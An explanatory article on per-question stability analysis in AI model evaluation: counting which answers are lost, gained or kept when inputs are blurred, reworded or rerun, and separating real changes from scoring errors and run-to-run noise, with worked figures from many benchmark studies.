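# Per-question stability analysis: whether AI model failures reverse or persist when inputs change

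## What per-question stability analysis measures

Per-question stability analysis measures whether an AI model's answer to each question stays right, stays wrong or switches when the input changes. The evaluator asks the model the same questions under several versions of the input, such as a sharp photograph and blurry copies of it. Most evaluations report only the average score under each version, and that average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

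Suppose a model answers 100 questions about photographs, once with sharp images and once with blurry ones. It gets 70 right each time, so the averages show no harm from blur. Comparing the answers question by question shows that the results differ on 30 questions. The model gets 15 of these right only when the image is sharp and the other 15 only when it is blurry. Of the remaining 70 questions, it gets 55 right both times and 15 wrong both times.

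### The four-cell table

| | Right on blurry image | Wrong on blurry image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on sharp image** | 55 (kept) | 15 (lost) | 70 |
| **Wrong on sharp image** | 15 (gained) | 15 (wrong both times) | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The table yields two summary numbers. Net change is gains minus losses as a share of all questions, and it always equals the difference between the two accuracies. Here it is 0. Gross change is gains plus losses as a share of all questions, here 30 percentage points. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks results on individual questions when someone edits a prompt, uses the word "churn" for the number of gains plus losses.

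Losses and gains also nearly cancel in real data. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the order of the visual features that a small vision-language model passes to its language component. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the model scored 50 both before and after, having lost two correct answers and gained two. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models on 49 kinds of image alteration. Under one of these, a contrast adjustment called equalisation, nine models lost an average of 2.7% of their answers on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with images, and gained 2.6%. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the input the same and only switched on a cache that lets the serving software reuse earlier computation. One model's accuracy on school maths problems changed by an average of 0.00 points, although it lost 1.1% of the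 questions and gained about as many.

The two averages are not enough to reconstruct the table. If a model gets *a* questions right under one version and *b* under the other, out of *n*, the number right both times can lie anywhere between *a* + *b* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. In the example, the overlap could be from 40 to 70, so the losses could be from 0 to 30 and the gross change from 0 to 60 points. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit within each class of image. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works through a published case in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after revising its own work. Those totals are consistent with 8 to 17 losses and 0 to 9 gains. Filling in the four cells requires the model's answer to every question under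 both versions, which many published evaluations leave out.

Recording each answer, not just whether it was correct, is also useful. Wei and colleagues divide the questions that a model gets wrong both times into those with the same wrong answer and those with a different one. On a yes-or-no question, any change of answer changes whether it is correct, but on a question with ten options, a model can move from one wrong answer to another, and the four-cell table will not show the change.

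### Loss rate and correction rate

Net and gross change use all questions as their denominator. For many purposes, it is more useful to count only the questions that could have changed in the direction of interest. The loss rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, which is 15 of 70 (21.4%) in the example. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, which is 15 of 30 (50%).

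These rates determine the change in accuracy exactly. After the change, the right answers consist of the old right answers that survived and the old wrong answers that the model corrected:

new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − loss rate) + (1 − old accuracy) × correction rate

Subtracting the old accuracy from both sides gives the identity:

**new accuracy − old accuracy = (1 − old accuracy) × correction rate − old accuracy × loss rate**

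For the example, this is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.214, or about zero. The model corrects 50% of its wrong answers and changes only 21.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy stays the same because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

The same loss and correction rates can raise or lower accuracy, depending on where the model started. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point about models that revise their own answers. With a loss rate of 10% and a correction rate of 30%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 10 points, a model at 75% stays where it is, and a model at 90% drops 6 points. In general, according to Reitich, accuracy rises only if the correction rate exceeds the loss rate multiplied by old accuracy / (1 − old accuracy). That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so at 95% no correction rate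 can make up for a loss rate above 1 in 19. A strong model that loses accuracy under blur and a weak model that does not may therefore have identical rates.

Three sets of published counts illustrate these quantities. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tests whether two models recognise a target shape in 498 images, first shown alone and then alongside competing visual content. Reitich tests one model on 500 arithmetic problems before and after it sees another model's worked solution. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) pools results from 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 kinds of image damage. The table gives all values in per cent or percentage points, and quantities missing from the papers are calculated from the counts.

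| Case | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Loss rate | Correction rate | Net change | Gross change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70.0 | 70.0 | 21.4 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| *Semantic Apertures*, GPT | 79.7 | 51.6 | 40.6 | 20.8 | −28.1 | 36.5 |
| *Semantic Apertures*, Gemini | 92.4 | 79.5 | 15.7 | 21.1 | −12.9 | 16.1 |
| Reitich, Llama 3.2 shown Mistral's solution | 83.8 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 39.5 | −16.4 | 29.2 |
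| Reitich, Mistral shown Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6 | 85.2 | 5.8 | 80.4 | +50.6 | 54.6 |
| Sui and colleagues, all models and damage | 52.0 | 44.7 | 23.2 | 10.0 | −7.2 | 16.9 |

The GPT and Gemini rows show why it is useful to compute rates. GPT corrected 21 of its 101 wrong answers and Gemini corrected 8 of its 38, so their correction rates are almost the same, though a rate based on 38 questions is rough. The whole difference in net change comes from starting accuracy and losses. For the last row, Sui and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers respond to image damage, so an ordinary set of questions would probably show less movement.

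Published results differ in their denominators and terms, so it helps to check both. Saxena and colleagues report one model's flip rate under mild glass blur as 11.7% in one table and 10.6% in another, with the same description for both. The model's accuracy on the original images is 90.2%, and 10.6 divided by 0.902 is about 11.7, so 11.7% is probably a loss rate, measured against originally correct answers, and 10.6% a share of all questions. A lost answer is also called a "harmful flip", a "negative flip", a "regression" or, in Reitich, a "corruption", a word that papers on images use only for damage to the picture.

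### Questions, conditions and reruns

A *question*, or item, is one scored unit of an evaluation with a fixed reference answer. A *condition* is one version of the input, such as clean, blurry or reworded, under which the evaluator asks every question. The *clean input* is the unaltered version. A *severity ladder* is a set of conditions that apply one kind of damage at levels from mild to strong, such as five levels of blur. A *flip* is any change between a right and a wrong answer.

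So far, the answer to each question has been either right or wrong under a condition. However, language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Asking it again under the same condition is a *rerun*, and the long-run share of reruns with a right answer is the question's *success probability* under that condition. A question with a success probability of one half will flip between two reruns half the time, even though the input is unchanged.

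In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) base their whole analysis on success probabilities. They ran each benchmark question 20 times on its own and 20 times with a long string of meaningless made-up words in front of it, spreading the second 20 runs over ten different strings. For each question, they then took the difference between the two success probabilities. The average of these differences is the net change. The average of their absolute values is what they call instability, the counterpart of gross change. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the net change was 0.0 points and the instability was 4.3 points, after subtracting the noise floor, the apparent change that reruns produce by themselves.

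Psychologists developed much of this analysis for tests taken by people. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same people take the same test twice, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions that measure the same thing with different wording or items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* treats rerunning a model as the closest analogue of test-retest error, and changing the prompt as similar to changing the test format. A careful rewording is close to a parallel form, but a blurred image is not, because it is meant to be harder. Severity ladders come from image recognition, where Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark (2019) applied noise, blur and weather effects at graded strengths. The practice of counting lost questions, which a model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong, comes from work on software updates. In *Positive-Congruent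 Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that two image classifiers with the same design and the same 78.3% accuracy, trained from different random starting points, differed on 10.4% of images. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the count to language models.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

People who look at these tables soon start to call some failures reversible, and the word covers three different events.

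In one pattern, the model fails at a mild level of damage but answers correctly at a harsher level. If the model was also right on the clean image, Sui and colleagues call this a transient loss, one of six classes used to sort questions across a ladder of damage levels. Under glass blur, the Qwen3-VL models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost 7.0 points of accuracy at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the high one. On average, at least 2.9% of the questions must therefore have been wrong at the low setting and right at the high one. If such a return is more than a lucky guess, the harsher image still contained enough information to answer the question, and the milder image presumably did too, so missing information is a poor explanation for the failure at the milder level.

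A failure can also be said to reverse when the model answers correctly after the same content is put another way, for instance when the evaluator rewords the question. This suggests that the model can handle the content but had trouble with how it was first presented. That inference holds only if the content is the same in both versions. *ReverseMath* (2026) compares maths problems with reversed versions, but a reversed problem is arguably a new problem, which may be harder or easier than the original.

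The third meaning is that the right answer returns when the evaluator removes the blur and shows the clean image again. If a model keeps no memory between calls, its weights are the same before and after the blurry image, and the next call contains nothing about that image, so its probability of answering correctly on the clean image is unchanged. Apart from chance variation, the right answer is guaranteed to return, and its return reveals nothing about the effect of blur. The same test would be informative for a person, because people tire, learn and remember. If the earlier exchange stays in the conversation, the model's success probability can change, but the model is then receiving the clean image plus a history, which is a different condition. Verma's cache is a smaller exception, in which the serving software carried computation over between calls and this changed some answers.

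For these reasons, *reversible failure* is best used only for a wrong answer that becomes right under another tested condition more often than it would from reruns alone. This definition includes the first two meanings but not the third.

### What people want to conclude

The method is attractive because each cell seems to have an obvious interpretation. A question that the model gets wrong under every condition seems to reveal a fundamental limitation. A right answer that becomes wrong under light blur seems fragile, or lucky in the first place. Published work already draws such conclusions. *ReverseMath* interprets the large number of lost answers as a sign that many correct answers on the original problems are fragile. Saxena and colleagues describe losses under image damage as "genuine failures" and gains as "lucky compensations".

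These are hypotheses, and they cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the four-cell table. Saxena and colleagues asked each question once per condition with random word choice turned off, and for that reason they regard the irregularities in their results as true model behaviour. But even with that setting, a model can be close to undecided between two answers, and then almost any change to the conditions will change its answer. Verma also turned off random word choice, and the three models tested still lost between 1.1% and 2.0% of the maths questions when only the cache setting changed. Under the mildest image damage in *VLM-RobustBench*, models lost 1.8% of their answers on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The losses are similar in size, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ.

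A test of these hypotheses would compare the model's success probabilities on each version of a question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with a clean image and incorrectly with a blurry one. If its success probability fell from 0.95 to 0.10, "fragile skill" is a fair description. If the probability was 0.30 on both images, blur had no effect and the results differed by chance. That happens in 21% of single-run comparisons (0.30 × 0.70), and the question lands in the same cell of the table as one with a real drop. A question the model always gets wrong is also ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, the reference answer may be wrong, the altered image may no longer be *answerable* (contain the information needed to reach that answer), or the evaluator may have tried too few conditions to find one under which the model succeeds.

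## Choosing the input conditions and scoring the answers

An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations in advance by choosing conditions that leave every question answerable, testing enough conditions to expose the failures of interest, and using scoring rules that do not themselves make results appear to change.

### Ordered and unordered conditions

An evaluator can apply blur, noise, resolution loss and word deletion in steps of increasing severity. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 of their 49 kinds of image alteration at three levels each. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resized the images for 1,200 questions to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels along the longer edge down to 112.

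Rewordings, layout changes and added irrelevant sentences have no natural order. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides software with 68 such alterations to text. The software applies one alteration per call, and users who want to combine several must chain them themselves.

When the input conditions form a ladder, an evaluator can report that a model lost an answer at level 2 and recovered it at level 4. Five rewordings have no natural order, so the evaluator can only count how many the model answered correctly. Listing them in a different order would change where the "recovery" appeared.

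A ladder of severity levels is ordered only if each level adds to the damage of the level before. Suppose the mild level deletes the word "left" from a question about what stands left of a lamp, and the strong level deletes three other words. The model may fail at the mild level and succeed at the strong one only because of which words are missing. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) acknowledges that its own levels are not cumulative. Each level draws its edits afresh, and an image that is darker at one level can be brighter at the next.

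One remedy is to nest the damage, so that the words missing at 30% deletion are also missing at 50%. Another is to draw several random versions of each level and average the results. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with up to three versions in its tests of 14 models on questions that combine text, images and sound. Averaging gives a fair estimate of a level's typical effect, but nesting is better for sorting individual questions, because the sorting depends on the exact sequence of right and wrong answers.

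Agents work through a task in several steps and often use tools, so the evaluator also has to decide where to alter the information. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applied three types of corruption at four places in the agent's interaction. The location of the corruption affected performance more than its type did.

### Severity and difficulty

The levels of a ladder are usually settings in image or text software, and they can be a poor guide to how hard a question becomes. On MMBench, averaged over nine models, Saxena and colleagues found that cutting brightness to a tenth of its original value lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The mildest setting of glass blur, which shifts pixels slightly to imitate frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because the models process an image in small patches, and glass blur disturbs the arrangement of pixels within a patch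 while darkening leaves it intact.

Like the Qwen models, the three InternVL models lost less accuracy as the nominal severity of glass blur rose. Their average loss was 9.8 points at the low setting, 8.3 at the middle and 7.1 at the high. Only the width of the smoothing is listed as changing between levels. Stronger smoothing may partly hide the displaced pixels. If so, the levels are not in order of damage, and a model that "recovers" at the high level has received an easier image.

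Such irregularities appeared in 30.2% of the ladders on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. A ladder counts as irregular if a model answers even one more question correctly at a stronger level than at a weaker one. If an alteration had no effect and the three results varied at random, they would come out in falling order only one time in six, so about 83% of ladders would count as irregular. On MMMU-Pro, a mild alteration lowered a model's accuracy by at most 1 point in 276 of 378 pairings. Many of the irregular ladders may therefore involve alterations that did almost nothing. The gap between 1.6 and 8.1 points is much harder to explain this way.

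Equal steps in a software setting can also change difficulty by unequal amounts. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, gained 15.1 points when the image's longer edge grew from 112 to 448 pixels, but only 2.4 more between 448 and 1,344. Nine of the 12 sizes lie in that upper range, where there is no reason to expect the results on most questions to change. A small pilot can show where accuracy starts to fall and where it reaches chance, so the evaluator can place most of the test levels between those two points.

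Severity levels for different kinds of damage aren't comparable, even when they share a scale. Kang and colleagues label their levels 10, 30, 50 and 70 for every alteration. At level 70, visual noise and word deletion each lowered scores by about 11 points on average, while lower resolution and one kind of blur lowered them very little. These results don't show that models tolerate blur better than word deletion at equal severity, because level 70 has no common unit across the two.

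### One alteration or several

Testing one alteration at a time makes failures easier to explain, but it misses failures that need two alterations together. Wan and Wang measured how many failures this misses, using 1,500 questions about images. They prepared five kinds of image alteration and five kinds of text alteration, each at four levels, which gave 40 single alterations and 400 combinations of one image alteration with one text alteration. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained character errors, but it answered "Brown" when both alterations were applied.

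The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly on the clean input and under all 40 single alterations.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed the clean and single tests | 540 | 658 |
| Share of these that failed at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Share of all combination runs that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| Share that failed another combination after passing the 25 strongest | 14.1% | 11.4% |

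The second and third rows differ so much because each question had 400 chances to fail. Even so, the failures cluster on particular questions. If they had been spread evenly by chance, at a rate of 0.51%, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once, which is more than the second row shows. When Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched successes turned into failures.

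The number of conditions therefore matters whenever a class depends on *every* condition or *any* condition. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 1,072 of the 1,500 clean questions correctly, but only 540 of those remained correct under all 40 single alterations. The claim that the model is "stable on half the questions it can answer" would be true for these 40 alterations but false for a set of 440. Testing only the strongest combinations can't replace testing the full set, as the last row of the table shows.

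This design also makes missing information an unlikely explanation when the model fails the combined test. That test uses exactly the same blurred image and altered wording as the single tests, and the model has already succeeded with each. Missing information remains a plausible explanation if those successes were guesses.

Two kinds of damage can also interact unexpectedly. When Kang and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, all 14 models did worse with 30% of the words deleted than with 70% deleted. They did not establish the cause. An evaluator who tested only matching levels, such as mild with mild and strong with strong, would have missed the effect.

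### Checking that the question is still answerable

If blur has made a street sign illegible, a wrong answer about its text is no evidence about the model's reading ability. The first step, before sorting the questions into classes, is therefore to check whether each question can still be answered from the changed input.

Kang and colleagues had human judges first remove 27 of 300 questions because of problems such as an ambiguous answer or a broken file. The judges then examined 19,944 altered versions of the images and sound clips and kept the 80.5% that a person could still interpret. The share they kept fell from 95.6% at level 10 to 87.1%, 75.3% and 63.9% at level 70. Rejection rates also varied widely by type of alteration, and at level 70 the judges rejected 83% of the versions in which a block covered part of the image.

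The check did not cover text alterations, on the grounds that people can still read the altered text. But deleting 70% of a question's words can easily remove something the answer depends on, even if the remaining words are legible. Word deletion and word shuffling produced two of the three largest drops in the study, so some of that loss may reflect unanswerable questions. Images raise a similar problem, because a person may be able to interpret a picture that no longer shows the detail needed to answer the question. Judges should see the question and the reference answer, and decide whether the altered input still supports that answer.

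Removing unanswerable versions creates its own selection effect. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, of which the model gets 90% right, and 40 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. Its clean accuracy is 74%. An alteration has no effect on the model, but the judges reject 30 of the hard questions because their details are now too small to see. Accuracy on the remaining 70 questions is 84%, an apparent gain of 10 points. Kang and colleagues suspect that this effect explains several small gains in their results, and they treat the drops for the four most heavily filtered alterations as lower bounds. A per-question analysis can avoid the problem by comparing clean and altered results on the same questions and marking the rejected versions as "not answerable" instead of wrong.

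People may also make more mistakes on the altered versions that pass the check. An evaluator can measure this by having people answer both the clean and the altered questions. If the model's accuracy falls by 12 points and people's accuracy falls by 4, the 8-point difference is a better estimate of the weakness specific to the model than the full 12-point drop. This assumes that the people are typical of careful readers and had enough time.

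Selecting questions by the model's own results causes a different bias. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested blur on 100 questions that two models had both answered correctly with clean images, and each model lost 3 points. Because the models started with every answer correct, their scores could not rise, so even random changes in their answers would look like damage from the blur. Measuring gains as well as losses requires running every question under every condition, including those the model first got wrong.

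#### Missing evidence in documents

A question can be unanswerable even when nobody has altered the input. Many tests based on long documents show the model only a section of the text, called a window, although the person who wrote the reference answer read the whole document. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) audited one such test of 470 questions about venture-financing documents. Alam searched both the source document and the window for the quotation supporting each reference answer, and flagged 36 questions.

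Alam then compared how stable the answers were. Twelve model configurations answered each question 20 times, and a question counted as unstable for a configuration if the 20 answers were not all the same.

| Questions | Number | Share of unstable results |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 427 | 8.7% |
| All flagged questions | 36 | 25.5% |
| Evidence missing from the window | 17 | 33.8% |
| Answer has to be calculated from numbers in the window | 17 | 18.6% |

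The third and fourth rows are subsets of the flagged questions. The calculation questions can be answered, but there is no sentence to quote for them, so an automatic search for quotations cannot replace a person's judgement. Alam excluded another seven questions from the comparison because their wording allowed two readings.

Alam tested whether missing evidence makes answers unstable by taking the ten questions where a repair was possible and giving each a new window of the same length that included the evidence. Instability fell by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 16.5 points to a rise of 4.9. With only ten questions, the result neither confirms nor rules out a useful effect. The flagged questions were also harder and mostly numerical, although the difference in instability remained when Alam compared only numerical questions. An evaluator therefore cannot use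 instability to detect unanswerable questions, or assume that a stable answer is based on evidence, and has to check the input itself for the evidence.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

Reworded questions must likewise keep the meaning of the original. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats an alteration as preserving meaning if the reference answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A language model judged 100 examples of each alteration on each benchmark. For the four riskiest kinds (typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words), three experts also labelled 35 examples each.

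Rules about which words may be edited can prevent many unintended changes in meaning. Wan and Wang never edited question words, negations, quantities, directions or anything containing a digit. Two annotators then examined 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them, which puts the true share of intact questions above about 98.7%. This is strong evidence that small edits, such as swapped letters, preserve meaning under these rules, but it does not apply to free rewording, where a whole sentence changes.

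In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested agents that solve maths problems and answer questions from documents. They compared the effect of paraphrases and synonyms in the input with that of changes in order, layout and irrelevant added text. Paraphrases tend to alter more characters than layout changes do, so Zhang and Guo compared samples with similar amounts of editing. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agent's answer more often than the other changes did, by an average of 19.69 percentage points. When they matched the samples by other measures of edit size, the gap was between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

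The most obvious explanation is that agents are sensitive to the words that carry a question's content, but some paraphrases may instead have changed the question. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether the answer would stay the same. Fixed rules produced the other group and kept every number, unit and question word. The paraphrase and synonym group, which showed more changes, is therefore more likely to contain errors of meaning.

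The gap also differs by model family. Without the Qwen models, it falls to 11.10 points, which implies that they average about 40 points. This may be because the Qwen models are small, or because of some interaction with paraphrases from the same family. If people independently checked the paraphrases that changed an answer, and a similar number that did not, the results would show how much of the gap comes from altered meaning.

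Random edits sometimes leave a short question unchanged because no word is selected. Wan and Wang compared every image and question string and found only 384,069 distinct inputs among the 661,500 planned for each model. Counting the repeats as separate conditions makes a model look more stable than the evidence supports.

### Missing answers

A model can also fail to give any answer, for example by refusing, running out of time or replying in a form the scoring software cannot read. Most evaluations count this as wrong, so a change in the model's willingness or ability to finish can look like a change in its knowledge.

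*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The agents had to run a simulator, find the relevant number in its output and choose an answer within 24 steps. Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.5% when it received an outline of the output and had to open the sections it needed, and 47.0% when the output appeared directly in its context.

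A four-cell table would show at least 47 gained questions, and a reader might infer that the model had become better at chemistry. In fact it had often used up its steps before answering. Of the questions it did answer, it got 94.0% right with the outline and 92.2% right with the direct output, which corresponds to about 50 and 102 answers. The score is the product of two quantities:

**accuracy over all questions = share answered × accuracy when answering**

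For the two cases, the product is 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.235 and 0.51 × 0.922 = 0.470. Almost all of the improvement comes from the first factor. Accuracy when answering also reflects more than skill, because the questions an agent finishes are probably the easier ones.

Excluding missing answers can even reverse a result. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on clean images and gets 75 right. On blurred images it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and gives no readable answer to 10. If the evaluator counts missing answers as wrong, blur lowers accuracy by 5 points. If the evaluator excludes them, accuracy on blurred images is 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, and blur seems to help. Kang and colleagues exclude unreadable answers when estimating accuracy and count them as wrong in significance tests, and they report both versions where the choice affects a conclusion.

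Per-question analysis works better with three recorded outcomes (right, wrong and no answer), which expands the four-cell table to nine cells. It also helps to record why an answer is missing, because a question should be retried after a failed network connection, whereas a refusal is part of the model's behaviour.

### Scoring rules that create or hide flips

The rule for comparing answers with the reference can produce flips by itself. If the reference is "1250000" and the software requires an exact match, a model that writes "$1,250,000" under one condition and "1250000" under another appears to change from wrong to right. Alam avoids this by comparing numbers as numbers and dates as dates.

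The problem is worst when an alteration affects the form of the answer. A reworded question may lead the model to reply in a full sentence, which a strict scoring rule marks as wrong even if the content is correct. Wan and Wang scored content and format separately. An older model, BLIP-2, seemed more sensitive to altered text than to altered images, but when only content counted, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Scoring only content hardly changed the share of questions that the two Qwen models failed under at least one combination.

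Loose scoring rules hide flips. Erol counted an image caption as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference caption. If the reference contained "dog", a caption that changed from "a dog on a red sofa" to "a dog under a table" would still count as correct. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 92.2% under this rule and one with 7 billion scored 91.0%, although the larger model led by 7.8 points on a separate set of questions about images. Erol warns against taking the similar captioning scores as a sign of equal quality.

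Small rates of scoring error matter more here than in an ordinary evaluation. If the scoring software misjudges 1% of answers, independently under each condition, about 2% of questions will appear to flip even if the model's answers never change in substance. By comparison, Saxena and colleagues found a gross change of only 2.8% for mild damage on MMBench. Scoring by multiple-choice letter, as they did, keeps such errors rare, but errors can be more common when another model judges free-text answers.

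Reading a sample of the flips by hand is the most direct safeguard against scoring errors. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions with only one failed combination, where a single scoring error would change the question's class. They confirmed 57. Four were correct answers that the judging model had rejected, and the rest involved disputed wording or problems with the question. They also reviewed 20 successes, since correcting only the apparent failures would bias the results in the model's favour.

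### Checklist

1. Use a severity ladder to study loss and recovery as damage increases, and unordered variants to study dependence on wording or context.
2. Run a small pilot to find the levels at which accuracy changes, and make each level include the damage of the previous one.
3. Compare the files and text strings to confirm that every alteration changed the input.
4. Ask people who have not seen the model's results whether each altered version still supports the reference answer. Include text alterations, and mark rejected versions "not answerable".
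5. Run all questions under all conditions, including those the model gets wrong on the clean input.
6. When combining alterations, reuse the exact images and wording from the single tests.
7. Keep the instructions, answer options and model settings the same across conditions.
8. Save the full reply and the extracted answer, and score each as right, wrong or no answer, with the reason if there is none.
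9. Fix the scoring rule before the main run, then check by hand a random sample of the questions that flipped and of those that did not.

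## Telling real changes from run-to-run chance

Even with well-chosen conditions and a sound scoring rule, some answers will differ between conditions by chance. Reruns show how many, and they have to come before the questions are sorted, because a label such as "lost" or "always wrong" is informative only if the question would probably get the same label again.

### Why answers change when the input does not

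Some of the variation between runs comes from the random choice of tokens, which are words or word fragments. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same answer, but often it doesn't.

Rounding is one reason results vary between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027, then 1.0, gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0, because the format has no number between 1.0 and 1.0078, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1.0. The order of such sums inside a model depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the server handles together. Users of a hosted model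 can't control the number of requests, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers a primary reason hosted models vary at temperature zero, as relayed in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

Rounding changes the text when two tokens are nearly tied, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different word. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model's first choice was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75%, and "have" in another, at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". They tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

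Reruns on an unchanged server can miss this kind of variation. When Verma reran a Qwen model with the same attention software, the output text differed on only 0.86% of prompts. Switching to another program for the same calculations changed the output on more than half of prompts. An evaluator who tests sharp images on Monday and blurry ones on Thursday could therefore mistake the effect of a server update for the effect of blur. Running all conditions in one session, in random order, reduces this risk.

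Agents vary more, because an early difference can change the steps that follow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 software repair tasks. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Another agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed results. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

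### Calculating the noise floor

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two reruns disagree (one right, one wrong) with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% for *p* = 0.5, 18% for *p* = 0.9 and zero for *p* = 1. The average of this probability over all questions is the noise floor for gross change.

Now suppose the success probability is *p* on the clean input and *q* on the altered one. The chance that single runs disagree is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which can be rearranged as *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Averaged over the questions, this gives:

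**expected gross change = mean of the two noise floors + average of (*p* − *q*)²**

If a question's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the expected disagreement is 86%, of which 72 percentage points come from the real change. If the rate stays at 0.30, the expected disagreement is 42%, all of it due to run-to-run chance.

Because of the squared term, gross change is poor at detecting small, widespread effects. If blur lowers every question's success probability by 0.10, gross change rises only one percentage point above the noise floor, while net change is the full ten points. Gross change is more useful when large gains and losses cancel out in the net change. Averages of absolute differences between estimated success probabilities also contain noise, which a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the runs) can estimate and remove.

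### Four runs of PHREEQC-MCQ-200

A model's answers to the same questions can change often from run to run. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with tools four times on the 200 questions of the water-chemistry benchmark PHREEQC-MCQ-200, giving it an outline of the simulator's output each time. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the three repeat runs, yet 118 questions (59%) were right in some runs and wrong in others.

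| Times right in four runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed questions | 40 | 44 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| Expected if success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected from a U-shaped spread | 55 | 31 | 28 | 31 | 55 |

If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a question is equally likely to be answered correctly in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its four runs. To see why, imagine drawing five random numbers between 0 and 1, one for the question's success probability and one for each run. A run is correct if its number is below the question's. The question's number is equally likely to hold any rank among the five, from lowest to highest, and its rank determines how many runs are correct. Each result therefore has a probability of one fifth, which is 40 of 200 questions on average.

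Under the even spread, 40 questions would fail all four runs even with no group of impossible questions, so the 40 questions with no right answer need not be the "hard core" that Zhang and colleagues describe. By the same argument, a question that has failed four runs has a 1 in 6 chance of being right on the next, because its number is already the lowest of five and the new run's number would have to be lower still. The chance that the question also fails the next four runs is (1/9) ÷ (1/5), or 5/9, so only about 22 of the 40 would still be "always wrong" after eight runs.

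Those figures depend on the assumed spread. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a U-shaped curve fits many benchmarks well, with models getting most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. GPT-5.1 averaged 50% accuracy over the four runs. At that accuracy, the U-shaped curve gives a question the model missed in all four runs a 1 in 10 chance of being answered correctly on the next. About 29 of the 40 such questions would still have no correct answer after four more runs. This curve fits these counts clearly worse than the even spread does.

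Some questions may still be impossible for the model. The counts would look much the same if 22 questions were impossible, 103 had a success probability of 0.36 and 75 had one of 0.84. If a spread of success probabilities predicts 40 questions in every group, at most about 22 questions can be impossible, although chance variation in the counts leaves room for a few more. Four runs are too few to tell whether there are 22 impossible questions or none, or which of the 40 questions the model failed every time would be impossible.

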